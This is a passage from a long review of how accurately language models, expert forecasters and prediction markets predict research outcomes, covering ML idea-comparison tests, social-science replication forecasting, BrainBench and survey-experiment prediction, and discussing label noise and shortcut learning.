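This search for shortcuts is more thorough than most tests get, but it has two gaps. First, Wen and colleagues kept only features that pointed to the winner in 25% to 75% of the test pairs, presumably because a more lopsided feature leaves few pairs for one side of the comparison. That filter excludes any feature that could produce a score of 77% by itself. Second, they checked features one at a time, so a judge that added up many weak cues could pass every check. The researchers say they can't rule out reliance on spurious features.

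Mule and colleagues tested for three shortcuts. Rewording the winning idea hardly changed the results. But nearly all their trained models favored the more recently published idea on the pairs with the largest score gaps. The models had no publication dates, so they must have inferred an idea's age from its content, such as the type of network it uses. This is a sensible strategy on a leaderboard, where later methods usually score higher, but it doesn't help someone choose between two ideas proposed in the same week.

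Publication bias can produce a similar shortcut. Suppose researchers try 100 new methods and 30 of them beat their baselines. If 27 of the 30 successes are published but only 7 of the 70 failures are, the new method wins 27 of the 34 published comparisons. A judge that always picks whichever idea looks new would be right on 79% of the published pairs, but on only 30% of all 100 comparisons.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because the failures are missing. A judge that had learned to tell a paper's own method from its baseline would show roughly this preference for complex, specialized ideas, but so would an accurate judge if complex methods really do score higher. Published pairs can't show which explanation is right.

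### Experiments that did not have to be published

Researchers can avoid publication bias by running all the candidates themselves. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used solutions that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. They paired 895 of these solutions to make 18,438 comparisons, and for each pair gave the judge the code for both solutions and a report on the data. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the better solution 61.5% of the time. A rule that chose the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time. Each solution appears in about 41 pairs on average, so the test provides much less information than 18,438 independent comparisons would.

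In a control experiment, the model scored 56.7% with the code alone, 56.8% with the code and a data report for the wrong task, and 61.3% with the code and the right report. If the model were relying only on a general preference for certain kinds of method, the right report would not have helped, so at least part of its advantage comes from matching the method to the problem.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran a similar test on 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions from earlier runs of AI research agents. Three leading models of mid-2026 or earlier scored between 64.7% and 67.4%. When the judge could run pilot experiments for five minutes before choosing, it scored 78.5%, and with four hours it scored 84.0%. Five minutes of experiments added more than 10 points, several times the gap between the best and worst of the three models.

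The size of that gain may be partly due to how Foster and colleagues labeled the pairs. They counted a candidate as better if it, or any later solution derived from it, reached the higher score. The agents had spent more effort developing candidates that did well early on, and a pilot experiment is a good way to identify those candidates. Still, research agents that used the judge's advice took about 15 hours to reach the performance they usually reached in 24. A judge of conceptual alignment work would normally have no pilot experiment to run.

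Newer models can also predict the size of an effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed changes to working solutions on eight tasks and then carried them out. Five models predicted the new score for 269 of these changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82%, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes, and accuracy varied a great deal by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

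The 82% is not directly comparable to a score on pairs of serious proposals. To balance the outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. A judge could do fairly well by recognizing whether a change was meant to raise or lower the score, although many changes had the opposite effect. However, the models did not overrate their own ideas, whereas in the proof-grading experiments most models did worst on proofs they had written themselves.

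Tabulated benchmarks remove the remaining doubt about labels because researchers have already trained every configuration in a fixed range and stored the results. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses two of these benchmarks to test general claims about which settings work, and can check each claim exactly against the table. However, a judge sees only ideas that fit the table.

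### How opinions change once someone carries out an idea

The unpublished ideas in the test by Wen and colleagues came from a larger project that also recorded what people thought of each idea before and after it was carried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from topics the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of these, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on average carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had scored the ideas alone.

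| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterward they scored lower on all four, though with only 43 ideas this reversal could be due to chance. Their scores fell further on every measure, and each difference is statistically significant.

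The researchers do not seem to have weakened most of the AI ideas. They made about three changes to each idea, whether human or AI, all to details of the experiments. Six AI ideas did lose something substantial, because they called for human evaluators and the researchers used automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out does not change the result.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. People reading only an idea often assumed that the experiments would succeed and rated it accordingly. They seldom noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements or a poor choice of metric, which became obvious in the finished paper. But the same reviewers also read the human ideas, whose effectiveness scores barely changed, so the AI ideas must have either raised higher expectations or produced worse results.

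An idea's score before it was carried out also poorly predicted its score afterward. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the two, and a moderately negative one for excitement about AI ideas. Ratings from a handful of reviewers are noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but noise would not make the scores of AI ideas fall further than those of human ideas. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* cites a related finding by Jiang (2026) that ideas judges rate as more novel tend to turn out worse.

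The later scores are still opinions, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, with only six on safety. Even so, the study gives reason for caution about using ratings of ideas as labels, because a judge trained to match the reviewers' first scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas. The expert ratings of AI safety proposals in TASTE correspond to those first scores, and conceptual work often has no later experiments whose results could correct them.

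### What fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning on about 10,000 pairs raised a small model's accuracy from chance to 77%. The model may have learned to judge how well a method suits a problem, or it may have learned which kinds of method win in published NLP papers. The preference for recent ideas and the poor results in other fields both suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the gain. The 67.5% accuracy on conference papers suggests that it doesn't account for all of the gain, or at least that the patterns extend beyond one set of leaderboards. The same question applies to judges trained on citation counts, with far more data and a weaker outcome.

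Knowing what usually wins is part of judgment. Experienced researchers rely on it too, and it is valuable as long as the same patterns hold in the new case. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this directly by giving a language model written records of past experiments and asking it to predict the effect of changes it had not seen. Their 2,653 records cover nine *environments*, each with its own model, data and measure of success. The records come from the researchers' own runs, so they include failures.

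Wang and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Records from the same environment raised the average from 0.51 to 0.77 across five environments. Records from other environments helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 across a partly different set of five.

Local records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one environment, and the worst model with records scored higher (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Raising one model's reasoning effort from lowest to maximum improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised its score to 0.89 even at the lowest effort. Much of what looks like good research judgment on these tasks may be knowledge of what has already happened in a particular setting.

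Wang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical technique that relies on similarity alone, predicting the effect of a change from the most similar changes on record. It usually did better than a language model given no records when predicting within an environment, but across environments it did worse than that model in every case, averaging 0.36 against 0.63.

A change involving Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, shows why. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so the technique predicted an improvement of 0.018 in the measure of success. But this change was tested in Nanochat, which already used Muon, and it made the result worse by 0.036. The language model without any records predicted a decline of 0.035, presumably because it took Nanochat's starting point into account.

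A fine-tuned judge that had learned only the regularities of one literature would be prone to the same mistake as the similarity technique. The language model's success here is encouraging, but all five environments in the transfer test involve training small language models to predict text, and all use the same measure of success. Despite these similarities, in one environment, called Marin, outside records did not improve the model's choice of which three of sixteen changes to try.

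## Replicated science: predicting which published findings hold up

Many of the machine-learning tests rely on scores that researchers reported for their own methods. In psychology, economics and other social sciences, independent researchers sometimes run a *replication*, which tests a published finding again on new data. For example, one paper reported that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time, and a replication would look for the same effect in new participants. A tester can give a research judge the original paper and ask whether the replication will succeed.

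### What counts as a successful replication

A tester needs a rule for labeling each replication a success or a failure. Usually, a replication counts as a success if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. A result is significant if its *p-value*, the probability of getting an effect at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied this rule to replications of 164 papers from 54 journals, and 49% of the papers replicated. They then tried 12 other rules on the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The most generous rule pools the original and new data, so a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication. Rules that compare the sizes of the two effects are among the strictest,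 partly because they fail a replication whose effect is much larger than the original. Across papers, the median correlation between pairs of rules was 0.51, so a judge's score will depend partly on which rule the tester picks.

These replications were part of SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find better ways of assessing the credibility of social science. SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers who repeated the original analysis on the original data got at least roughly the same result for 74% of 143 papers. When independent analysts chose their own methods for reanalyzing the data of 100 papers, 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. But the program's various measures of credibility were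 only weakly related to one another, so a judge who can predict replications may be poor at predicting whether a finding holds up under a different analysis.

A successful replication doesn't show that the original explanation was right, either. Tyner and colleagues point out that both studies may share a faulty measure or a confounding factor, in which case the effect will reappear and the original authors will still have misunderstood it.

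### Why a perfect judge would lose marks

Even a well-run replication can fail by chance. Suppose a tester has 100 published findings, of which 50 are real effects and 50 are flukes, and each replication has 80% power. It then detects a real effect four times out of five. When there is no effect, it has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction, because the 5% threshold covers both directions. On average, the labels come out like this:

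| | Replication succeeds | Replication fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real effects | 40 | 10 |
| 50 flukes | 1.25 | 48.75 |

A judge who knows exactly which effects are real agrees with the label on 40 + 48.75 findings, and so scores about 89%.

A successful replication is a more reliable label than a failed one. In this example, about 17% of the failures are real effects, but only 3% of the successes are flukes. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, found the same asymmetry when they modeled real research. They estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero for an economics experiment with a p-value of 0.05. A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%.

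The power that replicators report can make the labels look more reliable than they are. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the one in the original paper. But published effects tend to be too large, because small studies often reach significance only when luck exaggerates the result. The median effect in the original SCORE papers was a correlation of 0.25, against 0.10 in the replications. If a real effect is half as large as the original paper reported, a replication with a reported power of 99.6% has only about a 64% chance of detecting it. A replication with a reported power of 90%, the usual level in the earlier projects in psychology and economics, has about a 37% chance.

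*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated all 13 of SCORE's rules for deciding whether a replication succeeded, using sample sizes like those in the program. None of the rules was reliable at typical sizes, so one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a verdict. This matters less for comparing judges, since all of them are scored against the same noisy labels, but a score of 75% may be closer to the best possible than it appears.

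### Surveys and prediction markets

Since 2012, researchers have asked their colleagues to forecast replications before the results are known. In a survey, participants give each finding a probability of replicating. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A contract price of 0.70 can be read as a 70% chance of replication.

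*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects. Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran the first, on psychology, and Camerer and colleagues ran the ones on economics (2016) and on social science papers in *Nature* and *Science* (2018). The remaining project forecast the results of Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. In the table, the constant guess is the score a judge would get by giving every finding the more common label in its project.

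| Project | Findings | Replicated | Constant guess | Survey | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 51% | 66% | 73% |

In the pooled results, markets and surveys both predicted replication clearly better than chance. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56. The difference in accuracy could easily be luck. Both were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

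Each project is too small to support much on its own. In economics, neither the market nor the survey did better than predicting that every finding would replicate. The markets were right about 36 of 45 findings (80%) in the two projects whose replications had the most power, and about 39 of 58 (67%) in the other two. Label noise would produce a gap like this, but with so few findings it could also be chance.

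The markets' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, only three replicated, but about a third of those predicted to replicate failed. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of those failures were false negatives from the projects with less statistical power. A funder could still use such a market to find doubtful results.

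Later results with people have been similar or somewhat weaker. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making and found correlations of 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys. With 28 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the market runs from 0.07 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be very weak or higher than in the pooled data.

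Group discussion is another way to combine opinions. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues had five groups of five people with relevant expertise discuss 25 claims and estimate the chance that each would replicate. Their estimates were 84% accurate, with a margin of error of about 14 points if the claims are independent. People who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgments.

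SCORE used the same kind of group discussion, as well as prediction markets, on a far larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, only 37 of which had replications to check the forecasts against. The groups were right 68% of the time and the markets 73%. The Center for Open Science's announcement quotes 76% and 78%, which are the highest figures each method achieved across different measures.

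Both methods had an *AUC* of 0.76. AUC is a kind of pairwise accuracy, the probability that a judge gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't fall when a judge is too optimistic about everything.

### How much the original p-value already reveals

A much simpler method does about as well as the markets. Gordon and colleagues split the 103 findings by their original p-values. About 74% of those at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been correct on 75 findings, the same number as the markets. Gordon and colleagues took the 0.005 cutoff from an earlier proposal rather than choosing it to fit these results.

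To see why the p-value is so informative, imagine a field in which half the hypotheses are true, all true effects are the same size, and every study has 80% power. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is 2.4 times as likely to occur if the effect is real. The effect is then real with probability 2.4/3.4, or 71%, and a replication of the same size succeeds with probability

0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.025 = 0.57.

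A p-value of 0.005 is about 26 times as likely if the effect is real, and the chance of replication rises to 77%.

Vu and Faridani did the same calculation with a range of effect sizes. They estimated this range from the published results in each field, correcting for journals' preference for significant findings. Many real effects were small, so the forecasts are much lower than in the imaginary field. If the original finding has a p-value of 0.05, a replication of the same size has a 25% chance of success in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in the social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*.

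To compare these forecasts with the markets, they adjusted for the sample sizes the replicators actually used, then scored both methods on 70 studies. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The p-value method scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The p-value method did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied in psychology.

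This result makes it harder to use replications to measure research judgment. The traders could read the papers, the replication plans and everything else known about the topic, but overall they did no better than a formula that used only statistics from the original studies. They may still have had information the formula didn't use, particularly in social science, since combining the two might beat either alone. But a judge tested on replications has to predict them better than a crude rule based on the p-value.

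People without specialist training also predict replication better when they have statistical information. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from descriptions of the studies, which suggests that plausibility alone carries some information, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Plausibility was most useful when people agreed. According to a post about the study on the blog *Bayesian Spectacles*, the four findings that most laypeople expected to fail all failed, while the results were split five to eight for 13 findings on which they disagreed.

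### Machine predictions

Early work suggested that a statistical model could match the markets. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained a model on features such as sample size and effect size. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of new replications, with an AUC of 0.73.

SCORE's own AI systems did not support this. Three teams built them with quite different designs, including a market made up entirely of artificial traders. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), the systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

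The researchers designed these systems to predict what human experts would say, and had only a limited number of replication outcomes to work with. The experts could forecast replications fairly well, so a system that copied them closely enough should have picked up some of that skill. These systems seem to have learned roughly how optimistic experts are, but not which claims the experts had good reason to doubt.

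Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) describe an example of this kind of failure in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. They trained artificial traders on 402 replication outcomes, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. In April 2023 the traders forecast 30 further replications, of which 17 succeeded. The final prices were all between 0.61 and 0.76, so the artificial market predicted success every time, and its 57% accuracy was the same as the base rate of success.

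Chakravorti and colleagues also let researchers trade alongside the artificial traders. They conclude that these hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the artificial ones, and the hybrid markets' average error was lower in four of six fields. But they predicted 16 of the 30 correctly, one fewer than the artificial market. Neither result is enough to show that adding researchers helps.

Language models can also be used to imitate the participants in a study. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer as participants would in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. This is close to predicting the result of a new experiment. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an *F1 score* of 77%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive predictions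 that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. If "replicates" counts as positive, predicting that all 14 studies would replicate gives an F1 score of 78%.

These models are old, and SCORE began in 2019, so neither set of results is good evidence about the leading models of 2026. A more recent test is the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a contest for automated methods of any kind. For each claim, the teams received a short text and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They also had hundreds of earlier replication outcomes for training. The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25.

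In the first round, ten teams forecast 132 claims and none beat the constant forecast. The claims they rated in the top fifth replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. The organizers then released these outcomes as extra training data. In the second round, according to the Center for Open Science, all 15 teams beat the constant forecast on 130 new claims. About 78% of the top fifth replicated, against 33% of the bottom fifth. The overall replication rate was similar in both rounds (52%, then 55%), so the task had not become easier in that respect.

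The improvement only partly lasted. In round 3 of the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 8 of 15 teams beat the constant forecast on 41 claims about health behavior (Tyner, 2026). Claims with higher forecasts still replicated more often, at 61% for the top fifth and 29% for the bottom fifth, but many teams were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. Six of the teams were new, and with only 41 claims, a team could do better or worse than the constant forecast by luck. In every round, the figures also somewhat overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's best set of predictions.

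A constant forecast is a weak baseline when the contestants can see the p-values. On the 103 pooled findings, forecasting 74% for those with low p-values and 28% for the others would have given a Brier score of about 0.20. That score also overstates the rule's accuracy, because the two percentages come from the same findings it is scored on. Still, the Center for Open Science says automated methods must consistently beat 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. The p-value may be less useful on the contest's claims, because many of them came from surveys and economic data instead of laboratory experiments. The organizers would therefore need to run the same rule on those claims to learn what the teams' methods add.

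### Too few replications

Replications take a lot of work. The SCORE paper on 274 claims has 292 authors. Even if one judge had forecast all 303 claims in the contest's three rounds, its accuracy would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, too wide to separate judges of similar skill.

Pairing successes with failures does not solve the shortage of outcomes, because the pairs would share papers. The 37 papers with replications in the study by Mody and colleagues could form at most 342 such pairs, all based on the same 37 outcomes.

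Pooling old projects works for comparing people's past forecasts, but less well for testing new language models. The outcomes of the large psychology and economics projects have been public for years and may be in a model's training data. SCORE's outcomes became public in 2026, so they will have the same problem with later models. The contest's organizers avoided this problem by keeping the outcomes private until the teams had submitted their forecasts. After the first 132 outcomes were released, they could help train judges but were no longer a secure test. A tester therefore needs a continuing supply of new replications.

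### Which findings researchers replicate

The findings that researchers choose to replicate differ from the work a judge would assess in practice. SCORE began with a random sample, and 1,500 papers were eligible for replication. Researchers started replications of 198 of these and finished 164. Which ones they finished depended on cost, access to data and equipment, and whether a suitable team was interested. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. If cheap studies are easier or harder to judge than expensive ones, a judge's score on the 164 papers won't hold for the 1,500.

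In other projects, researchers chose the papers more deliberately. Camerer and colleagues took their social science papers from two of the most prestigious journals. In the study by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the coordinator chose experiments partly for their influence, and they had a median of 1,039 citations. A forecaster may have known for years which of these classic experiments other researchers doubted, but nobody knows that about a paper that came out last week.

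*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) comes closer to the situation of a judge reading new work. Its participants assessed 100 claims from preprints in a new area of research, so they had no long record of criticism to draw on.

Almost all of these tests also use claims with a significant positive result. SCORE excluded qualitative research and claims of no effect. Research proposals and conceptual arguments have no p-values. A judge that has learned to distrust p-values just under 0.05 will do quite well on replicated science, but this habit won't help it judge whether an argument about deceptive models is sound.

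## Neuroscience and social science: predicting the result of an experiment

Predicting what a new study will find differs from a replication test, where the judge already knows what the first study found. Tests of such predictions in neuroscience and social science have produced some of the most favorable results for language models compared with experts. Follow-up experiments on the neuroscience test also show how a model can get a high score without much scientific reasoning.

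### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each abstract but left the background and methods alone. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions or turned "decreases" into "increases", then made any other changes needed to keep the abstract consistent. The judge sees both versions and has to pick the real one. Neuroscientists made 200 of these pairs, and GPT-4 made another 100.

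The human judges were 171 neuroscientists, from students to faculty, with an average of ten years' experience. They were right 63.4% of the time on the 200 pairs made by people. Those who rated their expertise on the topic highest were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts. A model's score on 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance does not explain the 18-point gap.

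However, the 63.4% is the accuracy of experts working alone. If five experts each have a 63.4% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 74% of the time. Eleven such experts would reach 82%, about the same as the models. Real experts share some mistakes, so a real panel would gain less.

### Reading a choice from probabilities

The models did not answer in words. A language model goes through a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. From these probabilities, Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens it is

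perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading all the earlier ones. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

Suppose an abstract describes an experiment on a brain region involved in memory, and the versions end with "damage impaired later recall" and "damage improved later recall". With invented probabilities, the calculation for these four words looks like this:

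| | damage | impaired / improved | later | recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real version | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.86 |
| Altered version | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.76 |

The model chooses "impaired" because it gave that word three times the probability of the alternative. The text before the first altered word gets the same probabilities in both versions, so the choice depends on the text from that word onward. The model scores each version separately, so their order can't affect the answer.

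Luo and colleagues used the gap between the two perplexities as a measure of a model's confidence. They found that every model was more accurate on pairs with a larger gap, and that the experts were also more accurate when they said they were more confident. The gap would help someone decide which of a model's predictions to rely on, but this result doesn't show that a model that is 90% sure is right 90% of the time.

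Models tuned for conversation did worse than the versions without that tuning. Luo and colleagues also warn that asking a model for its opinion in words may give less reliable answers than reading its probabilities. A model that scores high on BrainBench may therefore not do as well as a research judge that writes its verdicts.

### Tuning, memorization and clues in the text

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models, Mistral 7B, on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The tuned model, BrainGPT, scored 3 percentage points higher, which is six more pairs out of 200. *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, from Neuroscience News, gives its score as 86%. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after tuning. More neuroscience training should make almost any neuroscience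 abstract easier to predict, including the altered ones, so the test is weak evidence that the model got better at telling real abstracts from altered ones.

To check for memorization, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. A text that zlib compresses poorly but a language model predicts easily was probably in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for the models whose training data was known, scientific articles in that data gave much the same results as articles outside it. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that models store papers as general patterns. It also means that the check can't detect whether a particular paper appeared once in a model's training data.

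Two other checks are more convincing. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier abstracts were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. A small model that the same group trained only on papers published before 2023 still did well.

The abstracts themselves may contain clues to the real result. An editor who reverses a finding can easily leave a later sentence that fits the original better. Luo and colleagues warned GPT-4 about this at length in their instructions, and listed edits that contradicted the conclusion among its earlier mistakes. People checked the final pairs, but subtle traces could remain. The background is also a clue, and no editing can remove it, because scientists usually write an abstract after they know the result and choose background that leads up to it.

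When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with the altered results, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that the models combine the results with information about the background and methods. That is probably right, but removing the rest of the abstract also removes its conclusion and any clues there. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models predict what the methods would produce or detect a mismatch between two sentences.

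### A small model and backward text

*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) examines whether the scores come from statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature or from reasoning abilities that models acquire through broader training. The researchers used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, which has 124 million parameters. They trained it from scratch only on neuroscience papers and only to predict the next token. The papers contained 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to train a typical model in the original study.

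It scored 63%, matching the experts. This depended on using tokens suited to the field, which kept terms such as the names of brain regions whole. The same training worked less well with GPT-2's ordinary tokens. A version with 774 million parameters beat the experts.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), the same group trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with all the characters in reverse order, so that "decreases" became "sesaerced", and tested them on reversed abstracts. At each of three sizes, the backward models did about as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest again beat the experts. The researchers compared only three sizes, so they could have missed a modest difference, but reversing the text clearly did not ruin performance.

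A backward model reads the conclusion first, then the results, then the methods. It seems strange that such a model could predict results at all, but probability theory explains why it can. The probability of a whole text is the same from either end:

P(methods) × P(results given methods) = P(results) × P(methods given results)

The scoring rule uses the probability of the whole abstract, so a model needs only a good estimate of which methods and results occur together. It can learn this from a large literature without representing why a method leads to a result.

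Luo, Sun and Love interpret the results similarly. They suggest that predicting findings may rely more on pattern recognition than on traditional scientific reasoning, and that many discoveries may be variations on noisy signals already present in decades of papers. The group concludes from the backward models that language models are general pattern-learning machines whose success is poor evidence of humanlike thinking. They still consider finding such patterns in 20 years of neuroscience an achievement, and they reject the description of language models as mere "stochastic parrots".

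The small models' results show that statistical regularities are enough to reach 63%. The larger models might have reached 81% by learning more of the same regularities, or they might have done some reasoning as well. Within the GPT-2 family, larger models also did better even though all the models had the same training text, so part of the gap probably comes from learning the same literature better.

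Models and experts also seem to go about the task differently. In the original study, the difficulty of the pairs correlated at 0.75 between language models, but at only 0.15 between models and people. Only about five experts judged each pair, which makes the human figures noisy and would reduce any correlation with them. Even so, the experts seem to have some knowledge that the models lack. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combined the two sets of answers according to confidence, and the combination did better than either alone. The study used the 100 pairs that GPT-4 had made because the models' lead was smaller there, so experts may add less on the other 200.

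The 15 language models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Running BrainBench on a leading model of 2026 would not bring the scores up to date, because the abstracts have been public for three years and are probably in the model's training data. The scoring also requires probabilities that outsiders can't see for many leading models.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

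Social scientists often run *survey experiments*, in which they randomly show people different messages and compare their answers to the same questions. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. The original researchers had *preregistered* all the experiments, which means they recorded their plans before seeing the results.

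Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants. They described a person to the model, showed it one of the messages and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many simulated people and took the difference between the average answers to two messages as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, equaling or beating human forecasters. For unpublished studies the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 can't simply have been recalling the results.

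*Nature* published a later version of this work in 2026. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The model would be very useful for choosing the best message but misleading about whether any of them is worth the cost. Combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, as it was on BrainBench.

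The later version also covers 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. They were probably lower because the interventions in a megastudy usually have the same goal. Across 70 unrelated experiments, a forecaster can score better by knowing that some topics are easier to change minds about than others, but this knowledge helps little in comparing interventions with the same goal.

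Other work from this period found similar accuracy, with some limits. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested language models on experiments in real settings instead of surveys. The models' accuracy was about 78% on 276 field experiments, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, a paper that evaluates language models as interviewers.

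*The AI interviewer* also describes a project by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. This may be because a pattern such as "threats make people more cautious" appears in many papers, while the conditions that reverse it may appear in only one. Interactions are also harder to detect in real experiments, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the original findings.

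### Forecasts by the models of 2026

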